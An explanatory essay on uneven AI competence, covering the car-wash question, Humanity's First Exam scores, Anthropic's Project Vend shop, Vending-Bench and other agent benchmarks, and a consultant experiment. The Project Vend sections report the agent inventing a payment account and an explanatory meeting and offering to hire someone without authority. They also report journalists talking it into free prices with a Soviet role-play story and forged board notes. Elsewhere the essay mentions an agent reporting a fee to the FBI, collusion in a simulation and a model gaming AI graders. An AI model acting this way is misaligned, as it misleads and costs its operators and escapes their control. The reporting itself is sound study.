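A model's general strength poorly predicts whether it will make this mistake. GPT-5.4 answered every question of the other four kinds correctly but only 47% of those about presence. GPT-OSS-120B, a weaker model from the same company, scored almost the same on the presence questions, at 48%.

### Is it a trick question?

Some people blame the question. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* quotes a social media user who called it a "stupid and unclear example". Marina Danilevsky, a researcher at IBM, sees such puzzles as tests of whether a model can work out what its user wants, and doubts the point of asking something deliberately unclear. For example, the question doesn't say where the car is, so the car could already be at the car wash.

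The coffee-shop comparison weakens this objection. If a model assumed the car was already at the car wash, a longer distance would not be a reason to drive that car there. Yet all six models that recommended walking 100 metres switched to driving at some longer distance, and five of them also switched when the trip was for coffee. They seem to have treated the errand as an ordinary trip, with some allowance for the car. But the comparison can't establish that the car-wash question is clear, because the coffee question doesn't have the same ambiguity.

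Jo tested the ambiguity more directly by telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was at home with her car parked in the driveway. Even then, it recommended driving in only 6 of 20 attempts.

The objection is somewhat persuasive for the car-wash question. More than a quarter of Rapidata's participants chose "walk", and Li and colleagues seem to have dropped a car-wash scenario because it failed their checks with human raters even after a rewrite. The objection is much less persuasive for the 100 pairs they kept, since at least four of five raters had to agree on the answer to each version. Leaving something out doesn't make a question unclear if people almost always interpret it the same way.

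### Do the models know the missing fact?

Models can often state the fact they failed to use. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended walking, Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked. In cases that began without special instructions, the model then corrected itself 95% of the time. The question was leading, but the model could hardly have answered it without the information that a car wash needs a car.

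*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested the problem on a larger scale, with 1,145 requests for help with impossible tasks, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or paying with a photograph of banknotes. The requests were full of numbers that could lead a model to start calculating. The right response was to point out that the task was impossible and not produce a plan. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, at 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5%, and eight of the 12 models scored below 30%. The models did worse on requests with more numbers. Wu and colleagues use the term "salience bias" for this influence of prominent but irrelevant details. The kiwi problem showed a similar effect in arithmetic.

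The scores don't show how often models fail in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues repeatedly rewrote requests that a strong model handled too easily and kept the ones that made it fail. People might also overlook some of the problems in these requests.

In 44% of its answers, GLM-5.1 recognised that something was wrong but still went along with the request. It rejected the request in only 27%. Wu and colleagues took such answers from four models and asked the models about the underlying fact without the surrounding task. All four answered correctly more than 90% of the time.

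They conclude that the misleading task suppresses knowledge that the models have. Their experiment supports this for the answers they retested, but the model had already noticed the problem in those answers, so it is unsurprising that it knew the relevant fact. The experiment doesn't show what happened when a model carried out the task without any sign of doubt, as Claude Opus 4.7 did in 31% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 60%.

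The difficulty of knowing which unstated facts matter is older than language models. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem, which was originally how a program that reasons in logic can work out what an action leaves unchanged without a separate rule for every fact. For example, walking to the car wash moves the person but not the car. Philosophers later used the term more broadly for the problem of picking out the relevant facts from everything one knows. Jo calls the car-wash question a clean modern example of the frame problem. It resembles the broader version, because a language model doesn't need a rule stating that the car stays at home. The model can usually state that fact when asked, but it doesn't always use it when deciding.

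### Stating the goal first

If a model has the knowledge, a better prompt might bring it out. Jo told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to describe the situation, the task, the action and the result, in that order. Its score on the car-wash question rose from 0 to 17 out of 20. In all 17 successes, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash, and in the three failures it described the task in terms of the person. Adding the details about the parked car raised the score to 19, and adding further background raised it to 20.

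A second study, Jo's *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), tested the same short prompt on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which got the question right in all 100 attempts. Jo didn't test that model without the prompt, so it is unclear how much the prompt helped. She then put the same four steps inside her interview-coaching product's prompt, which was more than 60 lines long. The model got the question right in none of 20 attempts with one user profile and in six of 20 with another.

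Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which may have made the model answer before reasoning. In a separate trial, it began with "Short answer: Walk", went through the four steps, and ended by recommending driving. Her explanation is plausible, but she didn't test it by removing those instructions. The long prompt also included instructions to play a job candidate and to keep most answers to 30 to 60 words, either of which could have interfered.

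A single question whose answer is always "drive" also can't show whether a prompt improves reasoning or just makes the model recommend driving more often. Li and colleagues checked for this by using their pairs of questions to test three similar prompts on four models. Only one of the 12 prompt-model combinations clearly improved selectivity, and only by about four points. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions first raised the rate at which it applied nonexistent constraints by about five points. Wu and colleagues got much better scores by telling two models to check first whether a task was feasible, but every task in their test was impossible, so the prompt may just have made the models call tasks impossible more often.

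Li and colleagues' required answer format may have contributed to the disappointing results. Models had to put their choice on the first line, so any model that didn't reason privately beforehand had to choose before it could follow the instruction to think.

Test-time reasoning may help more than instructions. Chris Hay of IBM says the models that fail are typically small or have their "thinking" mode switched off. In Wunderlich's test, the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 was right in eight of ten runs and the non-reasoning version in none. But Sonar Reasoning Pro was never right, and Kimi K2 Thinking was right only twice, so reasoning doesn't reliably solve the problem.

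### After the question became famous

A right answer to the original question is now weaker evidence of a model's ability. Danilevsky says that people can no longer use the example because models have learned it. When Opper asked again, Sonar Pro recommended driving and referred to the "AI car wash test" and the mistakes that models typically make on it. In a poll by Opper, Claude Opus 4.8 also recommended driving for the right reason, but this was a single answer to a question that had been widely discussed online.

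Not every model had learned the example. In Opper's *I want to wash my car*, an undated poll, 36 of 49 models answered that the user should walk. A model that has learned the example may also fail on a different errand. In July 2026, five months after the car-wash question spread, Li and colleagues asked models whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car. On average, the models recommended driving only 46% of the time.

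The strongest models in that study did much better, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got every question about presence right. More capable models released since then still failed some elementary tasks in Kelly and colleagues' exam of November 2026. The exam's scores cover many kinds of task, however, so they don't show how often these models miss an unstated fact.

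## How often do the best models fail tasks that most people find easy?

On *Humanity's First Exam*, the best models get 2% to 4% of answers wrong on a single attempt, a lower error rate than that of the people who checked the questions. But the models' mistakes are concentrated in a small share of the questions, and most involve pictures.

Kelly and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, collected 500 prompts from popular social media posts about elementary mistakes by AI models, public lists of failures, and elementary reasoning exams. They sorted the prompts into 23 basic skills and wrote new questions for each skill. A question had to test a single skill, be easy to explain, and need no special knowledge, and a model's failure on it had to look absurd.

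The final exam has 136 of these seed questions, covering 20 skills. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that at least three of four human raters answered each one correctly. Each seed has three variations, which change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. A seed and its variations form a family, and the exam has 544 questions in all. One question asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The researchers have published only 112 of the questions, to keep developers from training models on the rest.

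### Sixteen right answers

The researchers asked a model each question six times. The model could not search the web or run code. They scored single questions by pass@4 (at least one success in four attempts) and pass^4 (success in all four), and scored whole families of questions with versions of the same measures.

| Measure | What counts as success | Five best models |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | One attempt at one question is right | 96% to 98% |
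| Family pass@4 | The model solves the family at least once in four attempts | 100% |
| Family pass^4 | All four attempts at all four questions are right | 80.5% to 92.4% (average 85.8%) |

A standard way to estimate pass^4 from six attempts is to calculate the probability that four of them, picked at random, are all right. If a model got five of the six right, five of the 15 possible sets of four contain only right answers, so one wrong attempt lowers the estimate for that question from 100% to 33%.

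OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best of the 18 models, with 97.8% on single attempts and 92.4% on the stricter family pass^4. Google's own flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, had the lowest family pass^4 score of the top five, at 80.5%. It was less than two points behind Astra on single attempts but almost 12 points behind on family pass^4. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7% on family pass^4, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

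Small variations in a request also expose failures in following instructions, so the problem isn't limited to puzzles about pictures. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) tested 46 models on "cousin prompts", which express similar requests with subtle differences, and found that performance dropped by up to 61.8%.

### Do the errors cluster?

A model that is right 97% of the time would do quite badly on family pass^4 if its errors fell at random. The chance of four right answers in a row would be

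0.97⁴ ≈ 88.5%

and the chance of 16 would be

0.97¹⁶ ≈ 61.4%

The top five averaged 85.8%, so their errors must cluster. Some families produce many wrong answers, and most produce none.

The same figures show how strong the clustering is. At 97% accuracy, a model makes an average of 0.03 × 16 = 0.48 errors per family. If 14.2% of families contain at least one error, those families contain an average of 0.48 / 0.142, or about 3.4 errors. If errors were randomly distributed, the average would be 1.2. For Astra, the same calculation gives an average of between four and five wrong answers out of 16 in the families where it makes any errors.

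Errors cluster on any test whose questions differ in difficulty, whether people or machines take it, because most errors fall on the hard questions. This clustering affects which tasks a user should expect a model to fail. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that a model with these scores could fail most tasks that have many steps. If a model gets each step right 97% of the time, its errors are independent and it has no chance to correct them, failure becomes more likely than success at 23 steps. If errors cluster, the model may complete a long task made of steps it handles well but repeatedly fail a short one that includes a kind of step it handles badly.

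### People made more mistakes on a single attempt

According to Faisal, the human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, seven points below Astra. If that average refers to the final seed questions, one of the four raters was wrong on about 37% of them. "Easy" here means that most people, but not necessarily all, get the question right.

The comparison is surprising because the researchers chose questions that favoured people. They kept only questions that at least three of the four raters could answer and that at least one of five AI models had failed. The best models probably still did better than people because they are newer than the five used to choose the questions, which date from May and June 2026 or earlier.

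Faisal gives no human score for family pass^4. If people's errors occurred at random, someone with 90.8% accuracy would get 16 answers right only 21% of the time. People would presumably do better, because their errors would cluster too. Also, a person who overlooks a coffee mug will often find it on a second look, whereas a model may keep miscounting the same picture. To test this, researchers would have to give the same people several related questions and let them try each one again.

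The exam therefore shows that a model can score high on one attempt even if it often fails a certain type of question, but not that the best models make more elementary mistakes than people.

### Why the scores don't describe everyday use

The exam includes only questions that at least one of the five models had failed. This excludes most questions that models find easy, so the error rate is higher than on an ordinary set of simple questions.

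Suppose researchers write 1,000 questions. Each of the five models has a 1% chance of error on 900 of them and a 20% chance on the other 100, so the overall error rate is 2.9%. With five models and four attempts each, an easy question survives the filter with a probability of

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

and a hard one with a probability of

1 − 0.80²⁰ ≈ 99%

About 164 easy questions and 99 hard ones remain. The same models have an error rate of about 8% on these, nearly three times the original figure.

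The choice of models for the filter may also affect the ranking. Two of the five were from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If new models share weaknesses with older ones from the same company, the exam contains more questions aimed at Google's and Anthropic's weaknesses than at OpenAI's. This could have helped OpenAI's models rank highest, though it probably doesn't explain all of Astra's lead.

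Choosing questions that defeat current models also complicates claims of progress. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that frontier models made significant progress on the exam over the preceding six months. Scores would have risen somewhat even if the models were no better overall, because a new model with different weaknesses would do better on questions chosen to defeat the old ones. Google is running a public competition to find everyday questions that current models get wrong. If it adds those questions to the exam, scores could fall even if the models improve.

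In other ways the exam may make models look better than they are in everyday use. Its questions are short and have one right answer, but users often give vague instructions and expect a model to work out the rest. thezvi, who complained that Astra struggles to understand what its user wants, also writes that it seems very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. His complaint is compatible with Astra's first place, because the exam doesn't test how well a model interprets vague instructions.

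Even a perfect score would not show that a model is reliable enough for some jobs. Answers within a family tend to be wrong together, so the number of families matters more than the number of answers, and the researchers calculated their margins of error by resampling whole families. A model that passed all 136 families could still fail about 2% of similar ones, at the usual 95% confidence level. Kim, Gu and colleagues point out in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that critical applications may need 99.999% reliability instead of 99.9%, or one failure in 100,000 attempts instead of one in 1,000. Supporting the higher figure with ordinary random testing would take about 300,000 independent attempts without an error.

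Errors in the answer key also make it hard to measure failure rates at this level. If 2% of the official answers are wrong, a model that makes no mistakes will score about 98%, and testers may dismiss another model's real mistakes as faults in the key. *Large Language Model Benchmarks Do Not Test Reliability* found that such errors were pervasive in existing benchmarks and hid failures that models still made. The human check on *Humanity's First Exam* offers some protection, but Faisal describes it only for the seeds, which are a quarter of the questions. Twelve wrong answers in the key, out of 544, could account for all of Astra's errors on single attempts.

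### Counting mugs and reading clocks

Misreading a picture accounts for 73% of the wrong answers in the exam. Rojas reports that 31% of all wrong answers came from misjudging a position, direction or path, and 23% from miscounting objects. The 73% share is high partly because 316 of the 544 questions (58%) include a picture. But a question with a picture was still about twice as likely to be answered wrongly as one without, or more if some of the other errors also occurred on questions with pictures.

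Reading an analogue clock is a visual skill that most people have and many models lack. On ClockBench, which tests this skill, the top model scored 50.1% and people scored 90.1%, according to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. The newer models in Kelly and colleagues' exam may do better. But the 40-point gap shows how much that exam's average over 20 skills can conceal. The exam's human raters scored about the same as the people on ClockBench, while its best models scored far higher than ClockBench's top model.

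A shortage of varied training pictures is one likely cause. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) found that many models tended to answer "10:10" whatever time a clock showed. Advertisements and product listings often show clocks at 10:10 because the hands look attractive in that position, so the models had probably learned to associate clocks with that time, a shortcut much like relying on the ruler beside the skin lesion.

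If the clock in the picture showed 10:10, repeating the question would not reveal this shortcut, because the model would be right every time and its pass^4 would be 100%. Moving the hands would expose the problem, which is a good reason to test variations of a question as well as repeated attempts. The clock study avoided this difficulty by including few clocks that showed 10:10.

More training pictures may not be enough to teach models to read clocks reliably. *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time* (Fu, González and colleagues, 2025) examined why OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had trouble with clocks and whether fine-tuning, meaning further training on chosen examples, would help. It found that models were making progress, but tests with different clocks showed limits to how well they generalised. The Go program KataGo had a similar problem when it learned to defend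 against one kind of ring of stones and then lost to another.

### Why more reasoning helps less with pictures

Kelly and colleagues found that extra test-time reasoning improved results much less on visual questions than on text and symbolic ones. When a text question sets a strict rule for the format of the answer, for example, a model can check its draft against the rule and correct it. But more reasoning helps little if the model has misread a picture, as happened with the medical images.

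*Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* gives an example in which an ammeter, which measures electric current, showed 20 amperes. GPT-5 identified the scale as 0 to 100, worked through the problem and answered 26. The smaller GPT-5-Mini gave a clearly uncertain response and guessed 20. GPT-5 used the right method to read the instrument but misjudged the pointer's position, and its reasoning didn't correct the mistake.

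Tools might help more than reasoning in words. A model could use them to enlarge part of a picture or find the edges of each object. Kelly and colleagues excluded such tools to test the models themselves. A company that wants to count mugs would have no reason to exclude them, and could get better results than the models did on the exam.

### Does an occasional success show ability?

A model that answers a question correctly on only some attempts might have the ability but use it unreliably. The top five models' score of 100% on family pass@4 seems to support this, but the easier the answers are to guess, the weaker that support is.

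The question about mugs without steam has the answer 4. Suppose a model can't count the mugs but picks a number from 2 to 6 at random. It has a 20% chance of being right on each attempt, so its chance of at least one success in four is

1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59%

An occasional right answer to this question is therefore weak evidence that the model can count. The neon sign is much harder to guess because the answer is five colours in the right order. With eight possible colours for each letter, there are 32,768 combinations, so even one right answer would be good evidence that the model can sometimes read the sign.

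Faisal describes family pass@4 as solving a family at least once, which could mean one right answer to each of the four questions or one right answer to any of them. The random guesser would meet the stricter condition in only 12% of mug families but the looser one in 97%, so a score of 100% is strong evidence of ability only under the stricter condition.

Astra's four or five wrong answers in each family where it makes mistakes could also have different causes. It might get each of the four questions wrong about 30% of the time, which would suggest an unreliable ability. Or it might always fail one variation and always solve the other three, which would suggest that it can't do that variation. Both patterns would produce similar scores on single attempts and on family pass^4, but separate results for each question would distinguish them.

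Extra reasoning gives a model more computation but no new training, so if it turns wrong answers into right ones, the model already had what it needed. This often seems to be true for text questions. Reasoning helps only slightly on visual questions, which suggests that models more often fail them because they can't see the necessary details, although a model might also see a detail correctly on one attempt and miss it on the next.

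The difference matters to anyone who repeats a question in the hope of getting a reliable answer. If a model is right 70% of the time and its attempts are independent, the majority answer from five attempts will be right 84% of the time. If it is right 30% of the time and usually makes the same mistake, the majority answer will be right only 16% of the time. A user who doesn't know how many mugs there are can't tell from the answers alone which case applies.

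## What goes wrong when an AI agent is left to run a job?

A chatbot user can check an answer before acting on it, but an agent acts on its own answers, so one mistake can change the situation in which it makes its next decision. Running a small shop tests this well because most of the decisions are easy, but making them sensibly for weeks is hard.

### Claude as shopkeeper

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and a tablet for payment. The agent, which the staff called Claudius, chose what to stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and dealt with customers through Slack messages. It could search the web and keep notes, and it emailed Andon Labs when it needed a person to restock the shop.

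The AI agent Claudius lost money, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend*. It was good at finding suppliers of obscure products and refused orders for sensitive items. But when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. It quoted prices for metal cubes without researching them and sold the cubes for less than it had paid. For a time it told customers to send money to an account it had made up. It also gave discount codes to people who pressed for them and gave away a tungsten cube.

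Claudius's mispricing of the cubes was an error of analysis. It could have looked up the figure it lacked, which would have made the right price obvious. No missing figure explains the discounts, which were an error of context. Claudius treated a customer's wish for a lower price as a reason to lower it, although its instructions were to make a profit.

One employee asked why Claudius offered Anthropic staff 25% off when 99% of its customers were Anthropic staff. If a drink cost the shop $2 and had a list price of $2.50, the discount would cut the price to about $1.88, and the shop would lose about 12 cents on nearly every sale. Claudius agreed that this was an excellent point and announced a plan to drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Like the models that could explain why a car wash needs a car, Claudius could state the relevant fact when someone raised the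 issue but didn't reliably use that fact afterwards. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests.

The strangest episode began on 31 March, when Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected that it had no body, it repeatedly emailed Anthropic's security team. It returned to normal after recording in its notes an imaginary meeting at which security had explained the episode as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode. The recovery isn't reassuring either, because Claudius invented an explanation instead of finding its mistake.

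### More tools and a manager

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which the company switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It gave Claudius a customer database, a web browser, a way to collect payment before ordering, and a stock list that always showed what each item had cost. It also told Claudius to check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the shop opened branches in New York and London.

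Anthropic counts the compulsory checks among the most effective changes, but the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the newer models. Part of the improvement may also have come from the customers, Anthropic's staff, who had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals.

Another addition was an agent called Seymour Cash, which acted as Claudius's chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently, but approved nearly 90% of them overall. Anthropic points out that Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. A second copy of a model is a weak check on the first because both can make the same mistake, just as several Waymo cars can enter the same closed lane.

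The remaining errors were mostly about context. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security officer at $10 an hour. This was below California's minimum wage, and Claudius had no authority to hire anyone. During a vote on a name for the new chief executive, it accepted one employee's unsupported claim that a whole section of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", then announced that a member of staff had been elected to run the business. Both agents were also ready to sign a contract for onions at a price fixed months in advance, which a 1958 US law forbids. Few human shopkeepers would have known about that law, so the onion contract is weaker evidence of poor judgement than the other two cases.

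Anthropic then let outsiders try. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) recounts how nearly 70 journalists at The Wall Street Journal twice talked Claudius into cutting every price to zero. The first time, they persuaded it to embrace its "communist roots". This took one reporter more than 140 messages, in which she told Claudius it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, according to a first-hand account in Hebrew, Globes' *זה מה שקרה כשסוכן AI מונה לנהל את מכונת החטיפים במשרד*. The second time, they forged notes of a board meeting that suspended the authority of Claudius's AI supervisor. Claudius also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, gave both away, and finished more than $1,000 in the red.

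The journalists were trying to trick Claudius, so their results show its worst-case performance and don't contradict the better results in Anthropic's offices. A forged memo might also fool a human shop assistant, though the Soviet story almost certainly wouldn't. In Anthropic's later experiment, Project Deal, agents traded on people's behalf in an internal marketplace. That is a different job, so the experiment can't show whether a newer Claudius would resist the same tricks.

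### The same business, five times over

A real shop runs only once, so nobody can tell how much of its result was luck. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had already introduced a simulated vending business that each model could run five times from the same start. The agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, emails wholesalers to order stock, and instructs a second agent that stands in for a human worker. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages, and the score is the value of the cash and stock at the end.

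Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, averaging $2,218, compared with $844 for a person who worked at the same task for five hours without preparation. But Claude's results varied widely. Only three of its five runs made money, and the worst ended with $476, less than the $500 it started with. Since the two unprofitable runs ended with between $476 and $500, the three profitable ones averaged about $3,370.

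The bad runs usually started with a small misunderstanding. For example, a supplier confirmed a delivery date, and the agent ordered its worker to stock the machine on the morning of that date, before the goods had arrived. The worker reported an error. A person would have waited or checked again. In one run, Claude declared the business closed, discovered that the $2 fee was still being charged, and reported this to the FBI as a cybercrime. In another, OpenAI's o3-mini began writing its commands as ordinary text, which had no effect, and continued for about 1,300 messages. The agents rarely recovered, but Gemini 2.0 Flash did so once after comparing the date of a delivery email with the date of its failed attempt to restock.

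Backlund and Petersson found little support for the idea that the agents failed because they forgot things, even though the agents could see only the most recent part of their history. Claude's sales stopped, on average, 51 days after its memory filled up, and across nine models there was hardly any correlation (0.17) between when the memory filled and when sales stopped. In a separate test of one small model, a larger memory made the results worse.

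The human baseline is a single person, so it can't show how much people's results vary. That person thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however many times they repeated the task, which is plausible but was not measured.

### Newer agents

Andon Labs later made the simulation harder. It now covers a full year and includes dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 ended with an average of just over $8,000 and Gemini 3 Pro with just under $5,500, both starting with $500. GPT-5.1 was too trusting and in one case paid a supplier that had gone out of business. In a version with competing machines, Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals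 in simulated vending competition* (2026), though competition makes that figure hard to compare with the others.

Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000 a year, nearly eight times what Opus 4.6 made. Nobody appears to have tested this by having people play the full year, so the figure is a target rather than a measured human baseline.

In *AutoVend* (October 2026), Shi, Li and colleagues tested recent models by having each agent manage 20 vending machines and a shared warehouse for 180 simulated days, with customer demand modelled on a real company's sales. Each restocking visit to a machine cost 35 yuan. For comparison, they wrote a conventional program that follows fixed rules for ordering, pricing and restocking.

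The program turned 40,000 yuan into about 211,000. GPT-6.1 Sol beat it in all three of its runs and averaged 309,000. The other four models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Kimi K3, averaged between 92,000 and 148,000, and none of their 12 runs matched the program. Some models' results varied widely. Kimi K3's standard deviation was 46% of its average, compared with about 11% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

All 15 runs made money, unlike many in the 2025 simulation. The two simulations differ too much to prove that agents have stopped collapsing, but the failures Shi and colleagues describe are less dramatic. Claude Sonnet 5.5 left machines empty on a quarter of machine-days, often while the right products sat in the warehouse. Kimi K3 ordered 80 more units of a product that wasn't selling when it already had 2,158 in storage. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash paid for a visit to add four items to a machine it had restocked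 the day before.

### Would a client accept the work?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent can finish a complicated job, rather than keep a simple one going as in the shop tests. It uses 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on the platform Upwork, in fields such as architecture, game development, video and data analysis. Each project comes with the original brief, the files the freelancer received, and the work the freelancer delivered. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200.

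Human evaluators judged whether the agent's work met the brief as well as the freelancer's did, and whether a reasonable client would accept it. They didn't use a checklist, because work can satisfy every item on a list and still look unprofessional. Evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time. The best agent of October 2025 passed on 2.5% of projects, or about six.

That score is now more than a year old, so it isn't a reliable measure of current agents. Even in 2025 it depended partly on which work the index contained. OpenAI's own test, GDPval, also from 2025, asked models for reports, plans and other professional documents. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts rated the best model's output at least as good as a professional's in just under half of those tasks. Mazeika and colleagues deliberately included less writing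 and research and much more design, audio and video. Together, the two results are good evidence of jagged competence, because many clients would pay similar amounts for either kind of work.

The index also gives people a perfect score by definition, since the freelancer's own work sets the standard. A second freelancer with the same brief might sometimes fall short of it. The researchers excluded projects that required talking to the client, so the index doesn't test the kind of judgement that Claudius lacked.

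### Accuracy and reliability

A success rate measures how often an agent finishes its tasks, but not whether it fails at the same ones each time or how severe its failures are. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) borrowed four further questions from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people.

Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. For outcomes, they calculate

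consistency = average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)²

where *p* is the agent's success rate on a task. Take two agents that are each right half the time. One always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the rest, so it scores 1. The other has a 50% chance on every task and scores 0. A user can learn what to give the first agent but can never rely on the second. Unlike pass^k, this measure rewards an agent for failing predictably. Rabanser and colleagues also measure whether the agent takes similar steps and spends similar amounts of time and money.

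Robustness is the agent's accuracy under altered conditions divided by its normal accuracy. The alterations include tools that stop responding, reordered data and reworded instructions. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.75.

Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results. The main measure is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome. An agent that always claims to be 90% sure but succeeds 60% of the time scores 0.67. If it claimed 60%, it would score 0.76 without getting better at the job.

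The safety score combines how often an agent breaks a rule, such as one against deleting data, with how much harm results. The researchers leave safety out of their overall score because an average can hide a rare disaster. An agent that caused the gravest kind of harm in 1% of its tasks would still score 0.99 on safety.

Rabanser and colleagues applied these measures to 15 models on two sets of tasks. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose considerably, but overall reliability rose only slightly. They say consistency and predictability most need work. Some of the lag may not matter to users who only want the answer, since an agent loses points for solving the same problem in two different ways, though an auditor would care about that. The study leaves out deliberate attacks, so Claudius could have scored well and still been vulnerable to the journalists.

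### How small errors add up

Suppose a job has 100 steps, an agent gets each one right 99% of the time, and any error ruins the job. The chance of finishing is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If the agent notices and repairs nine out of ten of its errors, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage, and the chance becomes

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90%

The ability to repair mistakes therefore matters as much as the ability to avoid them. A tenfold improvement in either has the same effect.

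By the same reasoning, an agent is less likely to finish a longer task. Margondai and colleagues cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who found that a constant chance of failure per minute of work fits data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task agents can complete. If the chance is constant, an agent that finishes ten-hour tasks half the time would finish tasks of about three hours 80% of the time, and tasks of about nine minutes 99% of the time. Margondai and colleagues write that tasks must be four times shorter, rather than three, to raise the success rate from 50% to 80%, and they stress that estimates for near-perfect reliability are much less certain.

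The calculation is too pessimistic for jobs in which most errors do little harm. A shopkeeper who misprices one bag of crisps loses only a few cents. It is too optimistic when one error makes others more likely, as in the *Vending-Bench* runs where misreading a delivery date led an agent to abandon the business.

An agent may correct a mistake and later repeat it. In one *AutoVend* run, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of four machines when the warehouse held only three units. The system rejected the orders, and the agent sensibly sent all three units to one machine. Five days later it made the same four impossible requests and fixed them in the same way. An agent like this can finish each day's work but keep repeating the same mistake.

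### Would a better harness help?

Anthropic attributed most of Claudius's early mistakes to a lack of tools and careful instructions, and the second phase supports this explanation for errors of analysis. An agent that can always see what an item cost is less likely to sell it at a loss. Better controls also doubled Astra's success at standing bottles upright with robotic arms.

General-purpose tools are not enough, however. The agents in *AutoVend* had 18 tools, a permanent notebook and searchable sales records, and each model used its highest reasoning setting. Most still did worse than a conventional program that followed fixed rules. But Shi and colleagues gave every model the same instructions and no strategy, so their test doesn't show what a harness designed for the job could achieve. A business could let the conventional program order the stock and leave only unusual requests to the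 agent.

Errors of context are harder to remove with instructions, because a persuasive customer can talk the agent out of following them. A checkout that rejects any price below cost would have stopped the free-for-all in the newsroom, even after Claudius had been persuaded that it had a Soviet past. The shop would then need exceptions, for example to clear food about to expire, and someone with the authority to approve them. The journalists forged board notes to undermine that kind of authority, so the approval would have to come through a channel that customers can't reach.

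Fixed limits also cover only the failures somebody foresaw. Nobody had written a rule about onion contracts, and the deal fell through because a colleague happened to know the law.

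## Can people tell where a system will fail?

People can work safely with an uneven system if they give it only the tasks it does well or recognise its bad answers. Two large experiments tested whether people can do this, one with management consultants and the other with members of the public who needed medical advice. In both, many people who used the AI ended up with worse answers than a group working without it.

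### Consultants with GPT-4

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) introduced the phrase "jagged technological frontier" and reported an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The researchers first measured how well each consultant did without help, then randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short overview of how to write prompts. A journal published the study in March 2026.

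The researchers chose one assignment GPT-4 could do well and one it couldn't. The first was to develop a new product and plan its launch, which involved coming up with ideas, analysing them and writing persuasively. The second was a brand strategy case. Consultants had to combine figures from a spreadsheet with hints in interview notes. GPT-4 processed the figures correctly but missed a crucial point in the interviews, so its recommendation was plausible but wrong.

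On the product assignment, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher, according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026). Consultants who had scored in the lower half on the initial assessment improved by 31%, and those in the upper half improved by 11%.

On the brand case, 84.5% of the consultants without AI got the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who had also received the overview. Harvard Business School attributes the drop to over-reliance, because consultants tended to trust GPT-4's analysis and follow it to the wrong conclusion.

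The lower score of the group with the overview is weaker evidence, because the gap between the two AI groups is smaller and each had at most about 250 people. The gap may be partly chance. If it isn't, better prompts may have produced more convincing wrong answers.

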